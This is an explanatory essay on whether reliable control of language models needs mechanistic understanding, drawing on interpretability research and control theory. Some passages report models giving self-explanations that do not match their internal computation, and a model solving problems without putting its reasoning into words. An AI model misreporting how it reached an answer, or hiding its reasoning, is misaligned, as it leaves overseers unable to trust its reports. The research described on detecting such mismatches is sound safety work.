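# Whether controlling language models requires understanding how they work, and the case for studying language and mind

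## What is opaque about a language model

A large language model is a neural network that computes, for any stretch of text, how likely each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. To write an answer, an essay or computer code, the software repeatedly picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The companies that make language models can describe in full how they do it, but they cannot explain in any detail how the finished models arrive at their answers. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, publishes its research on the insides of models in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, and the researchers write on its front page that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Some people who work on AI safety conclude that nobody can control these models reliably until that changes. Others think that training and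 testing can make the models controllable without such knowledge. People do understand a good deal about language models, and knowing which parts they understand helps in judging this disagreement.

### From text to the next token

A neural network does arithmetic, so text first has to become numbers. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones, and gives each token an identifying number. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, in *microgpt* (2026), fitted everything after this step, including the training, into 200 lines of code. His model learns from a list of about 32,000 first names and makes up new ones. Its tokens are the 26 letters plus a marker for the beginning and end of a name. Large models have a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens but go through the same steps.

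For each token the model looks up a vector, which is a list of 16 numbers in Karpathy's model and more than 10,000 in the largest ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, just one in Karpathy's model and over a hundred in large models. Within a layer, a component called attention mixes some of the numbers from earlier positions into the vector at each position, in proportions the model computes afresh for each text. For instance, at the second "m" of "emma", attention can bring in the information that a vowel came two letters earlier. Another component, the multilayer perceptron, then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a table of learned numbers, replaces every negative result with zero, and multiplies again.

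The learned numbers in all these tables are the model's weights, also called parameters. They stay the same from one text to the next. The numbers the model computes while it processes a particular text are its activations, which differ for every text.

After the last layer the model computes one score for each token in the vocabulary. A fixed formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

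pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, and n is the size of the vocabulary. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and starts again. Karpathy's model produced "kamon" and "vialan" this way.

### How training sets the weights

The weights start out as small random numbers, so the model's first predictions are worthless. Training then repeats one cycle many times. The training program, the code that people write to produce a model from data, runs the model on a real text and checks what probability p it gave to each token that came next. The penalty, or loss, is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. The program then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss and by how much, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

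In Karpathy's example, a blind guess among 27 tokens has a loss of about 3.3. After 1,000 cycles the loss falls to about 2.37, which corresponds to giving the right letter a probability of roughly 9 per cent, compared with 4 per cent by chance. By then the model reproduces regularities of English names, such as rarely having three consonants in a row. Nobody wrote that rule into the program, which doesn't mention consonants at all.

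This first stage, pretraining, works the same way at full scale, on trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned survey of the research, it uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, called fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model in the same way on selected conversations. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, and people, another model or an automatic check score them. The training program then changes the weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable.

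Developers use fine-tuning to make a model polite, or to make it refuse to help with a crime. Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights as pretraining, in the same small steps. A developer who wants the model to refuse certain requests rewards refusals rather than writing a rule into the network, and the training program finds some change to the weights that produces more refusals.

Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps are output like any other text, and they can leave out part of the work that produced the answer. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

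### The training program and the trained model

The distinction between the training program and the trained model is central to this subject, but people often obscure it by speaking of "the AI" or "the algorithm" as if it were one thing. Programmers designed the training program for a purpose, and they can say what each part does and repair it when it fails. The program produces the trained model, a network of learned numbers that no person designed.

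On whether his model understands anything, Karpathy remarks that "the mechanism is fully contained in the 200 lines". He is right in the sense that the 200 lines specify every multiplication the model will carry out. But they do not contain the 4,192 weights, which determine what those multiplications compute. Karpathy himself points out that anyone can replace the file of names with a file of city names or short poems, and the same code will then produce a model that generates those. The code cannot account for the difference in what the two models can do, since it is the same for both.

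Chris Olah, who helped found the study of these inner mechanisms, likes to say that such systems are "grown more than they are built". In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, his colleague Dario Amodei repeats the remark and compares the developer to a gardener, who chooses the species, the light and the trellis but not where each branch will go. Developers similarly choose a language model's general architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm. Programmers build ordinary software more directly. A food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function, and another programmer can find it in the code.

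Training can produce a method quite unlike one a person would design. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract twelve. The network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers had written the training program and knew the task completely, but they still had to study the trained network to discover its method.

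### Why having every weight is not an explanation

A language model is opaque even to its developer, who has every weight on file and can record every activation. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, and reading one per second would take about 5,500 years. Reading them faster would not help much, as a very small case shows.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, trains tiny networks on simple tasks and tries to explain them completely. ARC's *AlgZoo*, its collection of these networks, comes with one that the researchers built by hand and that has just ten weights, each of them +1 or −1. It takes in two numbers, x and then y, and puts out two scores. In between it has two neurons, units that each hold one number, here a and b. This is all it does:

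1. On reading x, it sets a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x).
2. On reading y, it sets new values a′ = max(0, −a + b + y) and b′ = max(0, a − b − y).
3. It puts out a first score of a′ − b′ and a second score of −a′ + b′.

A reader can see every part of this network and compute its outputs by hand. For the inputs 3 and 5, a is 3 and b is 0, then a′ is 2 and b′ is 0, and the scores are +2 and −2. For the inputs 5 and 3, the scores are −2 and +2. Most people who followed every step would still hesitate to say what the network is for.

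The network finds the smaller of the two numbers and gives it the higher score. The first step splits x into a positive and a negative part, because a neuron here cannot hold a negative number. The second step recovers x as a − b and compares it with y, so that a′ holds any amount by which y exceeds x, and b′ any amount by which x exceeds y. The first score therefore always equals y − x, and the second x − y. Someone who knows this can predict the scores for any pair of numbers without running the network. They can also predict, before anyone has tried it, that reversing the signs of the four weights in the last step will make the network pick out the larger number. The list of weights contained all of this information, but not in a form that a reader could readily understand.

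ARC built that network knowing what each weight was meant to do. Trained networks are harder to explain. ARC requires an explanation to let people calculate a network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. By January 2026 its researchers had managed this for a trained network with 10 weights, and more or less for one with 32, but not for one with 432, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. They could say what five of that network's sixteen neurons do. They also designed a somewhat larger network that does the task with 99 per cent accuracy, but they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to parts of their design.

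### The parts that researchers look for

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by the internal parts and steps that cause it. The first difficulty is finding these parts. Single weights are too small to mean anything, so researchers began with neurons. This worked fairly well in models that recognise images. According to Amodei, the early studies found a neuron that responds to wheels and another that responds to cars, and the car neuron drew on wheel neurons active in the lower part of the picture. But in language models, most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated words and ideas.

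Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. A direction is a particular mix of many neurons rising and falling together. In the best-known example, which uses the vectors that language systems learn for words, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen", as though one direction stood for gender. This definition of a feature is loose. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three stricter ones without committing to any.

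The same paper explains why single neurons respond to a jumble of features. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were usually present, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 90 per cent of the inputs, the network kept all five and arranged them as the corners of a pentagon. This arrangement causes interference. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a feature that is fully present also registers at about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours. The interference is tolerable as long as two features seldom occur together, and most concepts are absent from most texts. Large models also have room for far more features,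 because the number of directions that barely interfere with one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. However, Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would generalise from their toy networks to real ones, and Sharkey and colleagues still treat it as open whether superposition is the right account or merely a useful one.

When features share neurons, researchers can separate them with a sparse autoencoder. They train this small extra network to express a model's activations as a combination of many candidate features, only a few of them active at any moment, and then to rebuild the original activations from those features. Anthropic used this method to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model from 2024. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more.

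A circuit is a group of features and the connections through which they produce a result. When researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they could trace how a feature for Dallas activated one for Texas, which, together with a feature for "capital", activated one for Austin.

Two simpler tools, probes and steering vectors, don't require a complete list of features. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect one property from the activations, such as whether a sentence is true. It shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from the activations to change what the model does. Anthropic did much the same when it amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated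 conversations.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a newer tool that puts activations into words. One copy of a model learns to describe an activation in ordinary language, and another learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The descriptions helped Anthropic examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, although the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward true descriptions.

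We can state what the ten-weight network computes and derive the rest from that statement, but none of these tools lets us do the same for a language model. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed mainly for such a full account, but Lindsey writes that over the past year it has shifted much of its effort to work that can help with safety sooner. Whether the lack of a full account matters depends on two questions. The first is whether people can get a model to behave as intended, reliably and in untested situations, without understanding its internal mechanisms. The second is whether they could understand those mechanisms at all without a theory of language and mind. We can easily say what the parts of a car engine are for because we know that the engine has to turn the wheels, but a language model has to produce language, and how people do that is itself unexplained.

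## What it means to understand a system

People who say they understand cars may mean that they can drive one, predict what it will do, explain how its parts make it go, repair it, or build one. Having one of these abilities does not guarantee having the others. Most drivers can operate a car without knowing what a piston does. The owner of an old car may be able to predict that it won't start on a freezing morning, because it has often failed to before, without knowing why. A student who has never driven can explain that the engine burns fuel in closed cylinders, that the hot gas pushes the pistons down, and that a crankshaft turns this motion into rotation, but may not be able to fix an engine that has stopped. A mechanic may fix it by replacing parts one by one until the fault disappears, without learning what the fault was. Someone with a kit and good instructions can build a car without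 knowing why the parts are shaped as they are.

The designers of most machines can explain how the machines work, because they had to decide what each part would do. The developers of a language model don't make most of these decisions. They build the model from nothing by running a training program. They can also repair a fault without locating it. If a model is rude, they can train it further until it is polite, and they don't have to find out which weights made the difference. The dispute is about whether developers who can operate, build and often repair their models also need to be able to explain how the parts make them work.

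Building a system can show that someone has a good explanation of it, but only if they build to a design. Kästner and Crook describe an example in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Chris Olah and his colleagues found a group of neurons that detect curves in the image classifier InceptionV1, with around 50,000 weights across five layers. They worked out that the early neurons respond to simple edges, and that later ones combine these into lines and then into curves. One of the researchers then followed this account to set the weights of a new network by hand. The new network responded to images very much as the original did, which is strong evidence that the account was right.

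### Marr's three levels

Explanations of the same system can also answer different questions. The neuroscientist David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished three levels for describing anything that processes information. His example was a supermarket cash register.

Explaining a system at the computational level means stating what it does and why. Marr's example was a cash register, which adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the cashier rings up the goods, or on whether the shopper pays for them in two batches. Someone who buys an item and returns it should have spent nothing overall. Addition meets all these conditions, whereas multiplication would make the whole bill zero if a single item were free.

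The level of representation and algorithm concerns how the system does this. The register needs a way to write numbers and a procedure for combining them. It might use decimal digits, add the rightmost ones first, and carry a 1 whenever a column comes to more than nine. The procedure depends on the notation, and this one would not work with Roman numerals.

The third level is the physical implementation, which may be gears in an old register and transistors in a newer one. A child adding on paper may follow the same procedure as the register with different equipment.

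Marr thought that these levels constrain one another only loosely, so someone can know one thoroughly and remain ignorant of the others. Knowing that a device adds doesn't tell us whether it does so by carrying digits. Conversely, a reader could follow every multiplication in the previous section's ten-weight network and still not see that the network was picking out the smaller number.

People understand the lowest level of a language model best. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, place the multiplications and the chips that carry them out at this level, and say that we know essentially everything about it in a formal sense. We know less about the higher levels. We can't define much of what a language model does, such as giving good advice, nearly as precisely as Marr defined addition. Arithmetic is easier because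 we know exactly what the task is and lack only the model's procedure.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for that procedure in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic. Haiku can answer 36 + 59 correctly without writing out any steps. To see how, the researchers trained a stand-in for part of the model that uses 30 million features in place of the neurons. They then calculated how strongly the features active on this sum influenced one another and the answer.

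They found two main pathways, which work in parallel. One estimates the size of the result. Features for numbers of roughly the right size activate a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates one for a sum near 92. The other works out the last digit exactly. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates one for a sum ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer. Like many people, the model has memorised the sums of single digits, but it doesn't carry. It performs the same task as Marr's cash register with a different algorithm.

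The researchers tested this account by changing features and observing the model's output. They had noticed that the feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in texts that contain no explicit sums. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year, which is 1959 plus the volume number, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model gave 1998, as we would expect from the account. In the original sum, suppressing the features for the final 6 also changed the answer to 98. But suppressing those for the final 9 gave 91, although by the same logic it should have been 92, so the account is incomplete.

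Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They traced the sum again in this longer conversation and found that the model had computed it with the same features as before.

The model's explanation describes a valid way to add, so checking the arithmetic could not have revealed that the model used a different method. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and to explain addition through different processes. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, in which people generally say they carried the 1. Its method for adding developed because training favoured whatever changes to the weights produced right answers, whether or not anyone had ever described that method.

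A model's account of its own workings is therefore one more output, which may or may not be accurate. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of this research for general readers, reports a case where the model wrote out its steps for finding the square root of 0.64 and the features matched them. When the model had to find the cosine of a large number, it described doing a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. Someone reading only the output could find both answers equally convincing.

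Researchers are trying to find out when to trust models' reports about themselves. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether training can make these reports more accurate. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained a model on a decision task and measured the correlation between the choices it described and the choices it made. The correlation was only 0.25 early on, when the model was already fairly good at the task, but it later rose to 0.83 although nobody had trained the model to describe itself. Even a close match doesn't show that the description draws on whatever produces the choices, so the paper proposes testing whether the two share an internal cause. That test involves looking inside the model, so self-reports don't remove the need to study its internals.

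People's reports about themselves raise similar problems. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses an experiment in which misleading feedback changed what people reported about their own decisions, particularly when the internal evidence for a decision was weak. Some people were highly confident in their wrong reports.

### Does explaining a thing mean being able to control it?

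The journal experiment, in which changing one feature changed the year, fits an influential theory of explanation. Woodward (2000) argues in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* that an explanation shows how one thing would change if we changed another. Hitchcock and Woodward write that it lets us answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

The change has to be what Woodward calls an intervention, which he illustrates with a barometer. Low readings go together with storms because low air pressure causes both. To find out whether the reading itself causes storms, we could let a random number generator choose a reading, move the dial there and fix it in place with a nail. Since the generator has nothing to do with the air pressure, any effect on the weather would have to come through the dial. We would find no effect, so the barometer helps us predict storms but doesn't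 explain them.

A probe can mislead researchers in this way, because it may detect information that the model never uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a stricter test for whether a pattern of activations represents something, such as the language of a text. The pattern must carry information about the language, and removing that information must make the model worse at its task. Inserting the pattern for another language must also make the model mistake one language for the other.

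Woodward defines explanatory relationships as those that people could, in principle, use to manipulate something. Anyone who controls a language model must know that doing one thing leads to another, and on this theory that knowledge is already part of an explanation. It may therefore seem trivial that controlling a model requires understanding it.

The knowledge needed to control a model may be very superficial. Developers know that if they reward refusals, the model will refuse more often. This qualifies as an explanation because it tells them what would happen if they did things differently, but it doesn't describe anything inside the model. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, points out that Woodward's approach allows high-level explanations as readily as detailed physical ones. If knowing any such relationship counts as understanding,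 then control requires understanding, but developers who have never looked inside a model already have it.

People who argue for interpretability claim that reliable control requires a more demanding kind of understanding. This mechanistic understanding is knowledge of a model's parts, organisation and causes that lets people predict the effects of untried interventions. Their claim doesn't follow from Woodward's definition, and it could be false.

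His theory does help to show what would make the claim true. He calls a relationship invariant if it continues to hold when we intervene, and it can be invariant over a wide or narrow range of changes. The link between rewarding refusals and getting them might hold for every request the developers tested but fail for one in an unusual format. The disagreement is then about whether training and testing can establish relationships that hold widely enough, or whether people have to know the mechanism to tell where those relationships will fail.

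### Explaining a part and explaining the whole

Knowledge of a mechanism can be narrow. Kästner and Crook criticise much of the research on explaining AI for what they call a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers choose a method to suit each decision and audience. One method, LIME, fits a simple formula to a classifier's behaviour to show which features of an input mattered most. Others might tell a rejected loan applicant what would have led the bank to approve the loan. Kästner and Crook accept that such explanations are useful but argue that no number of them can show how the system works as a whole. For that, researchers need to know which components matter, what each one does and how they work together. Kästner and Crook call this functional understanding and believe that safety depends on it.

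They support this with the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the important part of the picture would pick out the label, but that wouldn't explain why CLIP's answer depended on the label rather than the fruit. Researchers who examined the network found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to text about it. Once we know this, the mistake is no longer surprising, and we can expect similar ones with other objects and labels.

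Kästner and Crook say that no one could have foreseen this behaviour from ordinary reliability testing. That seems right for tests on ordinary photographs, but anyone who thought of putting a label on an apple could have discovered the weakness without examining the network's internals. Knowing about the neurons is valuable mainly because it gives people a reason to try such tests and to expect the problem to be general.

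The line between a part and the whole is also less clear than their argument suggests. Their main example of functional understanding is the work on InceptionV1, which explained the network's first five layers and the curve detector in particular. They also say researchers often don't need to examine single weights. They therefore recommend a direction for research without settling how far researchers have to go.

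Ayonrinde and Jaburi set conditions for an explanation of any size. To count as mechanistic, it must be:

- model-level, which means that it concerns the neural network itself and not the software around it, such as the code that picks the tokens or connects the model to other tools
- ontic, which means that it refers to things that really exist in the network and not just to useful rules of thumb
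- causal-mechanistic, which means that it goes step by step from cause to effect without unexplained gaps
- falsifiable, which means that evidence could show it to be wrong.

They also distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful to a model. It is behaviourally faithful if it leads to the same outputs, and explanatorily faithful if the steps in between match as well. Claude's explanation about carrying the 1 is only behaviourally faithful. The account with two pathways is much better, but it doesn't quite meet the standard of having no gaps. The researchers did not explain the model's attention patterns, and some of the computation ended up in "error nodes" that they could not interpret. They gained satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the texts they tried, and they chose their examples from those.

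### Degrees of understanding

Whether such gaps matter depends on what the explanation is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a rough explanation may be enough to monitor or steer a model, but that guaranteeing its behaviour may require a very precise one. Anyone asking whether people understand a model therefore also needs to ask how much they understand. The table lists five degrees of knowledge people might have about a model's internals. Someone who can predict a model well from its past behaviour alone, like the owner of the old car, has none of this knowledge.

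| Degree | What people know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known cause | One internal change that alters the behaviour in a predictable way | Amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature makes Claude mention the bridge |
| Traced case | The main steps from input to output for one text | Claude's route from Dallas to Texas to Austin |
| Explained ability | The parts and steps behind a whole type of task, and where they fail | The curve detector in InceptionV1, in large part |
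| Functional understanding | The main mechanisms of the whole model and how they interact, in enough detail to anticipate its behaviour in new situations | None yet for a large language model |
| Full account | A description from which people can derive what the model will do with any input | ARC's hand-built network with ten weights |

The research on addition goes beyond tracing a single case but doesn't fully explain the ability. Lindsey and colleagues charted how the model's features respond to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, not just to 36 + 59. But they don't yet know how the model recognises that it has to add in the middle of a journal citation or an astronomical table.

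## What it means to control a system reliably

Suppose a heating engineer promises to control the temperature of a room. To check whether the engineer has kept that promise, the customer needs to know which temperatures count as success, say 19 to 21 °C. The customer also needs to know which disturbances the heating has to cope with, perhaps any outdoor temperature between −10 and 30 °C, but not a window left open all night. And since every machine sometimes fails, the promise must include how often the room may be outside the target range, for instance one hour in a thousand.

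People control a system reliably if it meets a stated target under a stated range of conditions and fails no more often than a stated rate. The rate has to hold across the whole range, including conditions that nobody has tested. For a language model, the target might be to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. The range would cover every request that users might send, including requests in rare languages and attempts to trick the model. The acceptable rate depends on how much harm a failure would do. A developer may tolerate a model that is rude in one conversation in a thousand, but not one that helps with a chemical weapon that often.

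A system can behave well on average and still fail too often. A room that is 10 °C for half the day and 30 °C for the other half averages a comfortable 20 °C. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that developers typically test a model on hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day. A failure that happens once in ten million queries would almost certainly not show up in such a test, but at a billion queries a day it would happen about a hundred times.

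A worst-case guarantee is stricter still, because it means that no condition in the range causes a failure. Establishing one takes an argument that covers every condition, usually a mathematical proof. A measured failure rate, however low, isn't enough.

### Feedback without a model of the room

Engineers can sometimes get good control with very little knowledge of the system. A proportional-integral controller, or PI controller, can hold a room at 20 °C without any information about its walls. Suppose it takes a temperature reading every ten minutes. It computes the error e, which is 20 minus the reading, keeps a running total I, and sets the heater's power u in kilowatts:

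u = 0.5 × e + I

new I = I + 0.1 × e

The proportional part, 0.5 × e, responds to the present error. The integral part, I, grows while the room is too cold and shrinks while it is too warm. The engineer picks the numbers 0.5 and 0.1, and neither describes the room.

This example depends on facts about the room that the controller doesn't need. Every ten minutes, the room cools by a fifth of the difference between the inside and outside temperatures, and each kilowatt of heating warms it by 1 °C. When it is 10 °C outside, a steady 2 kW holds the room at 20 °C. If the outside temperature suddenly drops to 5 °C, the room loses 3 °C and gains only 2 °C in the next ten minutes, and the controller begins to respond.

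| Minutes | Room (°C) | Error e | Integral I | Heat u (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 19.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 1.30 | 2.10 | 2.75 |
| 30 | 18.7 | 1.29 | 2.23 | 2.88 |
| 60 | 19.2 | 0.82 | 2.57 | 2.98 |
| 120 | 19.8 | 0.23 | 2.89 | 3.00 |

The heater ends up at 3 kW, which is what the room now loses, although the rule contains neither this number nor the outside temperature. If insulation halved the heat loss, the heater would settle at 1.5 kW under the same rule. Åström and Hägglund (2020), in *PID Control*, give a short proof that this always works. If the temperature and the heat settle at constant values, the error must be zero, because otherwise the integral, and therefore the heat, would keep changing.

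The proof only applies if they do settle, and a delay can prevent that. Suppose each reading reaches the controller half an hour late, so that the heater is still responding to a cold room after the room has become warm, and vice versa. After the same drop in the outside temperature, the room cools to 17.0 °C, overshoots to 22.8, falls to 16.6 and rises to 24.0, and the swings keep growing. Cutting both 0.5 and 0.1 to a fifth of their values stops the swings, but the room then settles so slowly that three hours after the drop it is still more than a degree too cold.

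The engineer doesn't need a theory of the room to find these gentler settings. *Controller Design*, a textbook chapter, describes two common approaches, one starting from a very simple model of the process, typically with a time delay, and the other from experiments on the process itself. But the engineer must know that the heater warms the room rather than cooling it, and that its effect shows up soon enough.

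Controllers of this kind are very common. Åström and Hägglund cite a 2002 survey of over 11,000 controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, in which 98 per cent used PI control or PID, which adds a response to how fast the error is changing. They also cite a consulting company that judged only half of the control loops in paper mills to be working well, and bad tuning was among the main reasons the others were not.

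### The good regulator theorem

The room controller seems to contradict a famous theorem from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that anyone who wants to regulate a system well must make a model of it.

In their setup, a regulator takes an action R in response to the state S of a system, and the two together determine an outcome Z. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes:

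H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and grows as the outcomes become more scattered. They proved that the simplest regulator achieving the lowest possible entropy always takes the same action when the system is in the same state, so its actions are a function of the system's states.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that a best possible regulator sometimes sets the heater to low on a mild day, which gives 20 °C, and sometimes to high, which gives 25 °C. It could make the outcomes less scattered by choosing the more common of the two temperatures more often. If 20 °C went from 80 to 90 per cent of all outcomes and 25 °C made up the rest, the entropy would fall from 0.72 to 0.47 bits, so the regulator was not the best possible. A best regulator may still vary its actions in a given state if they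 all lead to the same outcome, but the simplest one always takes the same action in that state.

Conant and Ashby call this function a model because the regulator's actions mirror the system's states. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that making a model usually means reconstructing a system's structure from information about it. By Conant and Ashby's definition, a regulator that copied its input to its output would count as a model of any system, however complex. The proof also assumes that the regulator receives the exact state of the system, so it has nothing left to reconstruct. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that the function may be constant, in which case a heater stuck on high would count as a model of the weather.

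The theorem is weaker than its title in other ways too. Conant and Ashby admit that some equally successful regulators are not models, which they describe as unnecessarily complex. Entropy only measures scatter, so a regulator that always kept the room at 35 °C would score perfectly.

They make a better argument for models when they discuss feedback, which they call "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation". A controller that responds to errors has to wait for an error, and our room cooled to 18.7 °C before it recovered. Their example of a better regulator is a cow, whose skin senses cold air before its blood cools. An engineer could similarly put a thermometer outdoors and set the heat to 0.2 × (20 − outside temperature), which would keep the room at 20 °C. But the right multiplier depends on the walls, and if builders insulated them as before, this rule would heat the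 room to 35 °C.

Preventing errors can therefore require more knowledge than correcting them. This matters for language models because we want to prevent catastrophic answers rather than correct them afterward. However, the knowledge in this case is a single number, which an engineer could find by trial and error. Conant and Ashby likewise write that a model may have "simply developed as the regulator was improved".

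Other researchers have tried to prove something closer to the title. Wentworth shows that a regulator must store a real model of the system, meaning probabilities for its possible states, under four conditions. The regulator has to make the best possible decisions, it has to receive information in stages, it has to store no more information than it needs, and the later information has to determine which of many different tasks it faces. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently. But this is true even of a doorstop, whose "belief" never changes, so they don't conclude that designers have to start by building a model.

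In the dispute about language models, the system is the language model, and the regulator consists of its developers and their training programs, filters and monitors. Even if Conant and Ashby had proved everything in their title, the regulator's model of the system could be in any part of the regulator and would not have to be in a person's head.

### Later results on models and control

Francis and Wonham proved a more specific result in the 1970s, the internal model principle. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, explains that a controller that responds to errors and regulates perfectly must contain a copy of the process that generates the outside signals it has to deal with. His familiar example is the integral in a PI controller. The integral is a very simple model of constant weather, because it stays constant when the error is zero, just as the outside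 temperature stays constant after a sudden drop.

The integral does not model changing weather. If the outside temperature fell steadily by 3 degrees an hour, our controller would leave the room one degree too cold for as long as the temperature kept falling, because the integral only grows while there is an error. A second integral, which added up the values of the first, would remove this error.

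The principle therefore concerns the disturbances, not the walls. It also assumes perfect regulation, which a customer who accepts anything from 19 to 21 °C doesn't need. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) find one assumption behind a general version of the principle difficult to justify. If the principle carried over to language models, it would suggest that developers need to represent what users will do, rather than how the network works.

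Engineers traditionally use measurements to work out a system's equations and then design a controller for those equations. Research on data-driven control examines how much they need to learn about a system to control it. *Data informativity* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2019) shows that engineers can sometimes find a controller even when the data are not enough to determine the equations.

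An engineer can bring a machine to its target without fully knowing how the machine works. Let x be the machine's distance from the target and u the correction that the engineer applies. The engineer knows that the next distance will be a × x + b × u, but doesn't know a or b. In a single trial, x is 1, u is −1, and the next distance is 0.5, so a − b = 0.5. Infinitely many pairs fit this result, such as a = 1 and b = 0.5, or a = 2 and b = 1.5. If the engineer now always sets u to −x, the next distance is (a − b) × x. That is half the current distance whichever pair is correct, so the machine keeps approaching its target.

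This is a guarantee because the rule works for every system that could have produced the data. But it depends on a human assumption about the form of the equation, and on measurements without noise. Van Waarde and colleagues found that for some harder tasks, such as keeping the combined size of errors and corrections as small as possible, the data essentially do have to determine the equations.

*Weak and Strong Data Informativity with Structural Priors for System Analysis* (2026) contrasts this strong requirement with a weak one, which is met if at least one system consistent with the data has the desired property. When a language model passes its tests, the results alone meet only the weak requirement, because the same answers could have come from a well-behaved model or from one that misbehaves on other requests. Developers also know the network's general form, but it allows far too many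 possibilities to rule out misbehaving models.

Richens and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, asked what a capable agent must contain. They imagine an agent in an environment with a limited number of states, which can pursue goals made up of as many as n steps. For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They proved that anyone who can give the agent goals and observe its choices can work out roughly how the environment behaves. If an action leads from one state to another with probability P, the estimate P̂ satisfies

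|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

When the probability is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and goals have up to 51 steps, the estimate is off by at most about 0.11. With goals of up to 5,001 steps, the maximum error falls to about 0.01.

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a push opens a door 70 per cent of the time. We ask the agent to choose between having the door open on more than k of its next ten pushes and having it open on k or fewer. A perfect agent chooses "more than k" when k is 6 or lower and "k or fewer" when k is 7 or higher, so we can infer the 70 per cent from where it switches.

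Richens and colleagues call the recovered probabilities a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use this term in several senses. Richens and colleagues also proved that agents which only pursue immediate results don't need a world model. Their proof that the probabilities can be recovered assumed that the agent never acts at random and can observe its whole environment, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both assumptions.

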